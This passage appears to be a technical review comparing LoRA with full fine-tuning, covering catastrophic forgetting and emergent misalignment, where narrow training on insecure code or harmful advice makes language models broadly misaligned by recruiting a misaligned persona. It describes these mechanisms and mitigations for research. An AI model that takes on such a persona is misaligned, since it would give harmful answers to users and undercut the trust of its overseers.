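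Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the forgetting to intruder dimensions, which accumulated from task to task with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. This is plausible, since shrinking these dimensions reduced forgetting in models trained on one task. But the low ranks also had the highest learning rates, so learning rate could explain part of the difference between ranks.

This result depends on merging. If U₁ and U₂ are the updates for the first two tasks, the merged model has weights W₀ + U₁ + U₂ after the second task. Training optimised U₂ only for the second task, and nothing in the data penalised damage to the first. After six tasks, the combined update can have six times the rank of a single adapter.

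With separate adapters, the model uses W₀ + U₁ for the first task and W₀ + U₂ for the second. Training U₂ can't affect the first task, so Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate. The system then has to select the right adapter, and one task can't build on what the model learned from another. Each adapter can still impair general abilities while it is on. Storing a complete copy of a fully fine-tuned model for each task would protect earlier tasks just as well, but LoRA adapters take much less storage.

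Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reports the opposite result. Training BERT on four tasks in sequence lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. However, Pandey reports a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which is probably much too low for LoRA.

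Final accuracy was 64.5% for full fine-tuning and 59.5% for LoRA. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives averages of about 79% and 60%, respectively, just after training on each task. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. The LoRA model apparently forgot little because it had learned very little.

### When the methods match

*LoRA Without Regret* gives the most detailed account of when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, varying the learning rate for each setting. In supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, the methods performed equally well under four conditions:

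- The adapters cover all layers, especially the MLPs. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even with about the same number of parameters.
- The adapter has enough capacity for the dataset.
- The batch size, the number of examples per training step, isn't too large. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more, and a higher rank didn't help.
- The learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

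One can roughly estimate the capacity condition. A text dataset contains at most about one bit per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so it can store about 1.4 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of code that Biderman and colleagues used far exceed this capacity, so LoRA unsurprisingly fell behind there.

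Limited adapter capacity can't fully explain the gap, though. The code questions and answers contained only about 73 million tokens, which should fit into a rank-64 adapter. Yet the model with that adapter solved only 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes over the data, while full fine-tuning eventually reached 49.7%.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity because, in the simple version that Thinking Machines used, the model receives one reward per answer, or about one bit. In one experiment, the model generated 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 3 million parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning.

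Thinking Machines measured loss, reward, scores on competition mathematics and the length of the model's reasoning. The competition problems were not in the training data, but they test the same skill. The results show that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning, but not whether it forgets as much.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, measured both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on a general set of tests covering instructions, factual questions and reasoning:

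| Training | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Supervised, full fine-tuning | 50.6% | 34.2% |
| Supervised, LoRA rank 8 | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Supervised, LoRA rank 32 | 45.4% | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, full fine-tuning | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA rank 8 | 46.9% | 48.3% |

After supervised training, LoRA had again learned less and forgotten less than full fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the two methods were within a point of each other on both measures. Their results were also close after reinforcement learning on medical questions, where both models lost about 4 points on the general tests and learned almost nothing.

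The supervised results depend on the model. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, a rank-8 LoRA adapter lowered its mathematics score from 27.8% to 24.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 33.9%. LoRA also forgot more, with a general score of 36.6% against 39.8% for full fine-tuning. Li, Lu and Liu point out that Huang and colleagues used one supervised learning rate for all the adapter methods and trained each model once. A better rate might have helped LoRA, and differences of a point or less could be chance.

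Reinforcement learning may make LoRA and full fine-tuning behave more alike because it changes the model less. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training at similar performance on the new task. In that study, forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, regardless of the training method. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between this distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so the distance is a useful but incomplete predictor.

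LoRA also forgot about as much as full fine-tuning in the supervised training in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), when the adapters covered all the attention and linear layers. The researchers hypothesize, but do not test, that the models could already translate well, so the task required a smaller change than code or mathematics did.

### From different behaviour to different mechanisms

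Equal scores on the training task don't make LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent. If the two models differ on unrelated tasks, they compute different functions. But that difference doesn't show which model kept the pretrained mechanisms. A fully fine-tuned model might do badly on a general test because it now answers every question in the style of its training data, even though the old mechanism still works. A LoRA model might keep its score because another path through the network now does what the original mechanism did. In the study by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the model whose outputs had drifted further had kept more of the original circuit.

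A difference in behaviour may have a cause other than the low rank. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates also moved the main directions of the residual stream further from those of the original model, even at the same training loss. Before attributing a difference to LoRA, one would need to know how much two runs of the same method can differ.

Looking inside the models helps only if the measurement captures the relevant change. On the satellite photographs, LoRA and full fine-tuning spread out CLIP's attention by almost the same amount (0.98% and 0.99%), although one model kept twice as much of its accuracy elsewhere. But in language models trained on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found that the two methods moved activations in opposite ways along the persona direction.

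Interventions on the weights give somewhat more direct evidence about mechanisms. Li, Lu and Liu took models trained on mathematics and restored the pretrained singular vectors of the strongest channels, keeping the other changes. This reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker channels did, for all six adapter methods. In the models trained with LoRA, restoring the strongest channels lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 1 point in Qwen2.5-7B but by 27 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of Llama's new skill evidently depended on changes to the same channels that were involved in forgetting, whereas in Qwen the skill and the forgetting were largely separable. LoRA can therefore produce quite different solutions in different models.

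These channels still aren't mechanisms, since one channel may serve many computations. The study of objects in boxes is still the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it found that the original heads worked about equally well after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. Repeating it with several learning rates for each method, and measuring forgetting on other tasks, would show whether the model that forgets less also keeps more of its original circuit.

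## Whether low rank is what makes narrow training spread

If a small adapter activates a persona because it can't make enough adjustments to learn the narrow task directly, broad misalignment should decrease as rank increases, and full fine-tuning should cause the least. Drake and Eberstadt found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. But it doesn't hold for every model or kind of data, and their adapters may have differed in more than rank.

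### Insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model on the same 6,000 examples in the same prompt format, four times with each method. The instruction-tuned model's misalignment rate was 3.4% after LoRA at rank 32 and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The base model's rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. Subtracting the rate after training on secure code leaves an effect of 3.3 percentage points for LoRA in the instruction-tuned model (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3). For full fine-tuning, the effect is indistinguishable from zero in both versions.

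A fully fine-tuned model often answers ordinary questions with code, which is rarely counted as misaligned, so part of the gap could come from the format of the answers. Drake and Eberstadt also measured misalignment among only the coherent prose answers. They tried full fine-tuning at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, for one to three passes over the data, and the misalignment rate in prose never exceeded 1.6%, compared with 6.6% in one rank-32 LoRA run. In a separate test on a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of prose answers from 26% to 88%, but only 2 of 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned, so the code answers had been masking little misalignment.

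### Ranks 1 to 64

Within LoRA, the misalignment rate fell steadily as the rank rose:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt interpret this as a trade-off in which an adapter with more rank can learn the narrow skill itself and so relies less on the persona. Misaligned answers fall from about 83 in 800 at rank 1 to about 10 in 800 at rank 64, a drop too large to be sampling error. The evidence that the narrow skill improves with rank is much weaker, because its rate is the same at rank 1 and rank 32.

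Each rank also has only one training run, and runs differ a lot. The four-run average at rank 32 was 3.4%, not 5.1%.

An earlier experiment found a different curve. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed much the same explanation but expected misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, because an adapter with very low rank would be unable to learn anything new. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined, though it remained statistically significant at high ranks.

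In both experiments, high ranks cause less misalignment than some lower rank, but the results differ at the lowest ranks, where capacity is most limited. The difference could come from the model, since Cundy used the coding version. Cundy also found an overall misalignment rate of only around 2%, mostly from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. A limited-capacity explanation fits either curve, so neither result is a strong test of it.

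### Rank or update strength?

Drake and Eberstadt write that only the rank varied in their comparison, which suggests that α and the learning rate stayed the same. But they don't list the settings, so it is unclear whether anything else changed. They used rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. For their other adapters, all of rank 32, they report α = 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001, but they exclude the rank comparison from this description.

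Even then, the adapters would have differed in more than rank. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the usual scaling factor, α/r, shrinks the effective update as the rank grows. Dividing α by √r instead corrects for this, but the best learning rate can still change with the rank.

With α fixed at 64, the scaling factor is 64 at rank 1 and 8 at rank 64. Suppose that every channel of BA has a strength of 1 before scaling. If the 64 channels of the larger adapter point in orthogonal directions, both updates have a Frobenius norm of 64, but the rank-1 update has a strength of 64 in a single direction, while the rank-64 update has a strength of 8 in each of its 64 directions. If the 64 channels all point in the same direction, their strengths add up to 512, which makes the rank-64 update eight times as strong as the rank-1 update. Constant settings could therefore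 favour either rank, and finding out which requires measuring the finished updates.

Drake and Eberstadt's figures imply that training shifted the average activation by a distance of about 88 at rank 1 and 79 at rank 32, although the misalignment rate at rank 32 was half the rate at rank 1. Full fine-tuning shifted it by 154 and caused almost no misalignment. The overall size of the change therefore doesn't explain the pattern, but its concentration in a few directions might.

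The learning rate also affects how far narrow training spreads. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the narrow task, but 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. If a lower learning rate can reduce misalignment this much without any deliberate change of rank, a rank comparison needs a learning-rate sweep at every rank, ideally comparing adapters that have learned the insecure code equally well.

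Comparisons between studies are even harder to interpret. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, with rank-32 adapters on all target matrices. Both setups produced broad misalignment. But the rank-1 setup also had four times the α and twice the learning rate, so any difference in their results could have several causes.

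### Moving away from the persona

As the rank grew, the shift in activations from training also aligned less with the persona direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning it was −0.10, and it was negative in all four runs of the instruction-tuned model, averaging −0.07. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning is a different operation from LoRA, not just LoRA with a very high rank.

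That may be so, but the highest rank they tested was 64, in a model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. The cosine was already falling towards zero as rank increased, and it might have fallen below zero at rank 256 or 512. Cundy's experiment covered those ranks but didn't measure activations.

Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the instruction-tuned model away from the persona almost as far as insecure code did, with an average cosine of −0.065 against −0.073. The change of sign therefore can't be a response to the flaws in the code, as Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge. Only the positive movement under LoRA depended on whether the code was insecure, so this movement, rather than the change of sign, supports the idea of recruitment.

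### What full fine-tuning does instead

Drake and Eberstadt think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a dedicated solution for insecure code, so it never needs the persona. They tested several alternatives.

One is that full fine-tuning changes the weights too much, and that a smaller change would lead the model back to the persona. To test this, they added a penalty to the training loss,

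λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ₀ for their values before fine-tuning. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to where they started. Without the penalty, 1 answer in 800 was misaligned. At the three penalty strengths they tried, the counts were 6, 5 and 9. Drake and Eberstadt treat all of these as background noise.

However, the penalty also stopped the model from learning the task. The insecure-code rate fell from 9.9% to 1.1% at the weakest penalty and to zero at the other two. Training that barely teaches a model to write insecure code probably wouldn't recruit pretrained mechanisms. The test shows that making a full update smaller isn't enough to cause misalignment, but it can't rule out that the strength of a low-rank update matters.

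Drake and Eberstadt found no early spike in misalignment that would suggest full fine-tuning recruits the persona and later suppresses it. Across the eight checkpoints they evaluated, at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned. That rate came at step 11, when most answers were still in prose, and the secure-code model had a similar rate at that step (0.88%).

They also looked for a hidden trace of the persona in the finished weights. They kept only the R strongest directions of the full update and measured how this truncated update shifted the activations. If a few strong directions had recruited the persona and many weaker ones had cancelled it, the cosine should have been positive for small R. It was −0.12 for R = 1 and −0.08 for R = 32, the same as for the complete update. For a rank-32 LoRA model, it was +0.14.

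These results make early recruitment followed by suppression unlikely. But they don't show that full fine-tuning built a dedicated solution for insecure code, and one control casts doubt on that. At the end of training, the insecure-code rate was 10.8% for the model trained on insecure code and 9.7% for the one trained on secure code. The average security scores of their code were also close, at 32 and 37. Full fine-tuning evidently taught both models to produce code. If it taught neither much about security, the lack of broad misalignment is less surprising, and capacity may not be the reason for it.

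### Other models and other data

Low rank isn't sufficient to make training on insecure code cause broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank comparison on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Gemma-2-27B wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control after training (21% against 10%), but the difference in broad misalignment was borderline (1.7% against 0.5%).

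Schreiber and Goldstein tested a wider range of models. They trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA with α = 64, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal. Insecure code caused more misalignment than secure code in both runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one of two runs for three others. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect.

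Betley and colleagues also report almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and a stronger effect in OpenAI's larger models. They suggest that a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the training data, which weak models do badly. Limited adapter capacity is a less natural explanation for the trend, because an adapter of fixed rank has more trainable parameters in a wider model.

Low rank isn't necessary either. Training on insecure code also misaligned GPT-4o in experiments by Wang and colleagues, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning. Subtracting the persona feature suppressed that misalignment almost completely, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). So narrow training can apparently activate a persona even when the rank of the weight update isn't limited.

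Results from OpenAI's public fine-tuning service need careful interpretation because its training method is uncertain. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list by the researchers who first reported the effect, treats it as certain that the service uses some parameter-efficient method, the family that includes LoRA. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as full-weight fine-tuning. That paper found lower alignment after insecure-code training in both two GPT models fine-tuned through the service and two large Qwen models fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method because the model families also differ.

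Overt data provide clearer counterexamples. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, and about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The 7-billion-parameter version reached about 24%. When they truncated the medical update, misalignment rose toward the full rate as they kept more directions. In this model, broad misalignment came from an update spread over many directions.

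A simple explanation would be that openly harmful text spreads more than text whose harm is hidden. Drake and Eberstadt had a model rate how explicit the harm was in four datasets, then compared the ratings with misalignment after full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
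| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Among the three advice datasets, more explicit harm went with less misalignment, so explicitness can't be the only factor. The table has one run per model version and only four datasets, and the code differs from the advice in format as well as explicitness. Li and colleagues found that rewriting bad advice as code roughly halves the misalignment it causes. Rao and colleagues report that answer length can also confound comparisons between datasets. Their misaligned model seemed to recover permanently after about 40 examples of safe advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they equalised the lengths, further risky examples could misalign the model again.

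### Distance combined with capacity

Drake and Eberstadt propose that whether harm spreads depends on both how far the training task is from the broad misalignment the model can already represent and how much capacity the training method has. In Qwen2.5-32B, insecure code is far from that misalignment. A small adapter can't easily build a separate solution for the code, so it uses the misaligned persona, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the code without it. Bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, because learning to give patients reckless advice is similar to learning to give reckless advice in general, so misalignment follows with any training method.

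This accounts for the difference between code and medicine, but the distance is largely hypothetical. Drake and Eberstadt tried to measure it from activations, and the confidence interval for the difference between the medical and code datasets barely excluded zero (0.0002 to 0.036). They therefore rely on the slope of the training loss along the persona direction, but the slopes that ranked the four datasets correctly came from the fully fine-tuned models, after the misalignment had or hadn't appeared.

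For the original instruction-tuned model, the slope at least fits the effect of scale. On insecure code, it was near zero (+0.024) in the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.52 in the 32-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model apparently had no shortcut available. The sizes of these slopes aren't directly comparable, though, because the two models have different activation spaces.

GPT-4o is more of a problem because full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned it. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in that model, but they can't measure this. Without an independent measure of distance, one could explain almost any exception this way.

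If the account is right, training on nearby data should also spread under LoRA, which Drake and Eberstadt did not test. Other experiments support this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of their models under the same rank-32 setup in which insecure code rarely spread harm. Haseeb and Tahir's results with adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model also support the prediction. But most explanations of emergent misalignment would predict this too, so these results are stronger evidence for the importance of the data than for the role of capacity.

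The timing of misalignment fits the account less well. If the persona is an easy way to learn insecure code, misalignment should appear while the model is learning it. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had reached this level by step 8 of 40. They conclude that the harm comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly mastered the task, and that stopping early can often prevent it.

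A small effect could still have been present before it became significant. The decline in truthfulness also followed task learning more closely than the decline in general alignment did, so some of the spread may start early. In training on medical advice, misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through, and no checkpoint combined good task performance with intact alignment.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tried to specify what makes data near or far. They built 12 harmful datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising). They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one dataset at a time, always with rank-32 LoRA. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same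 subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would be more likely to give harmful financial tutoring than to write harmful summaries of medical texts. Prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer also produced more such answers.

In a second experiment, Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on artificial tasks, each with two possible answer rules, one called aligned and the other misaligned. When they then trained the model on the misaligned rule in one subject, that rule spread further to other subjects if the model had already learned the task well. They suggest that a well-learned task uses computations that many subjects share, so changing them has wide effects. This fits poorly with the idea that harm spreads because the model lacks the capacity to learn the narrow task, since a familiar task should need the least new capacity. The result covers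 only six tasks, and the "misaligned" answers have no harmful content.

The training signal matters even when the rank stays the same. Askin and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to learn from a misaligned teacher model on harmless prompts:

| How the student learned | Misaligned, varied everyday prompts | Misaligned, mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
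| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The original model scored 6.7%. At a single rank, the rate ranged from about 25% to 72%, depending mostly on the prompts and less on how the teacher supervised the student. Rank may still contribute, but rank alone would leave most of this variation unexplained.

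### Changing the training

If the adapter uses the persona as a shortcut, making the shortcut useless should prevent the misalignment. Presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise eliminated the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's instruction-tuned model, and the share of its code answers that were coherent also rose from 65% to 87%. In the base model, the same reframing lowered misalignment from 4.3% to 1.0%.

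The reframing also cut the share of insecure answers among coherent code from 27.8% to 9.7%. It prevented much of the narrow behaviour as well as its spread, so some of the benefit may come from the model learning less of the harmful task. Schreiber and Goldstein add that behaviours suppressed by this kind of reframing can return when a prompt is designed to bring them out.

Training with the persona direction removed from the activations is a more direct test. When Drake and Eberstadt did this, misalignment fell but most of the insecure-code behaviour remained. This is the best evidence that the adapter was using the persona when it could have learned the task another way. They didn't repeat the experiment at other ranks, so it doesn't show that low rank made the adapter use the persona.

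As described earlier, subtracting a fixed amount of the persona direction during full fine-tuning on medical data backfired, roughly doubling misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model. Larger subtractions increased misalignment more. In one run, it rose from 24% to 38% with a moderate subtraction and to 51% with one twice as large.

The compensation that Drake and Eberstadt suspect could work as follows. Suppose the training data favour an activation of 3 along the persona direction, and the experimenter subtracts 4 during training. The weights then have to produce 7 for the activation to end up at 3. When the experimenter stops subtracting, the activation is 7 instead of 3.

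Drake and Eberstadt take the contrast as a warning that removing the persona helps with covert data and can backfire with overt data. But the two experiments also used different operations. One removed a direction, which deletes whatever the weights write along it, while the other subtracted a fixed amount, which training can offset by making the weights write more. The experiments also differed in model size and training method, so the type of data may not be what reversed the effect.

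Compensation would also explain why steering the 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code didn't make it misaligned. If steering already supplies the persona during training, the weights don't have to change to produce it.
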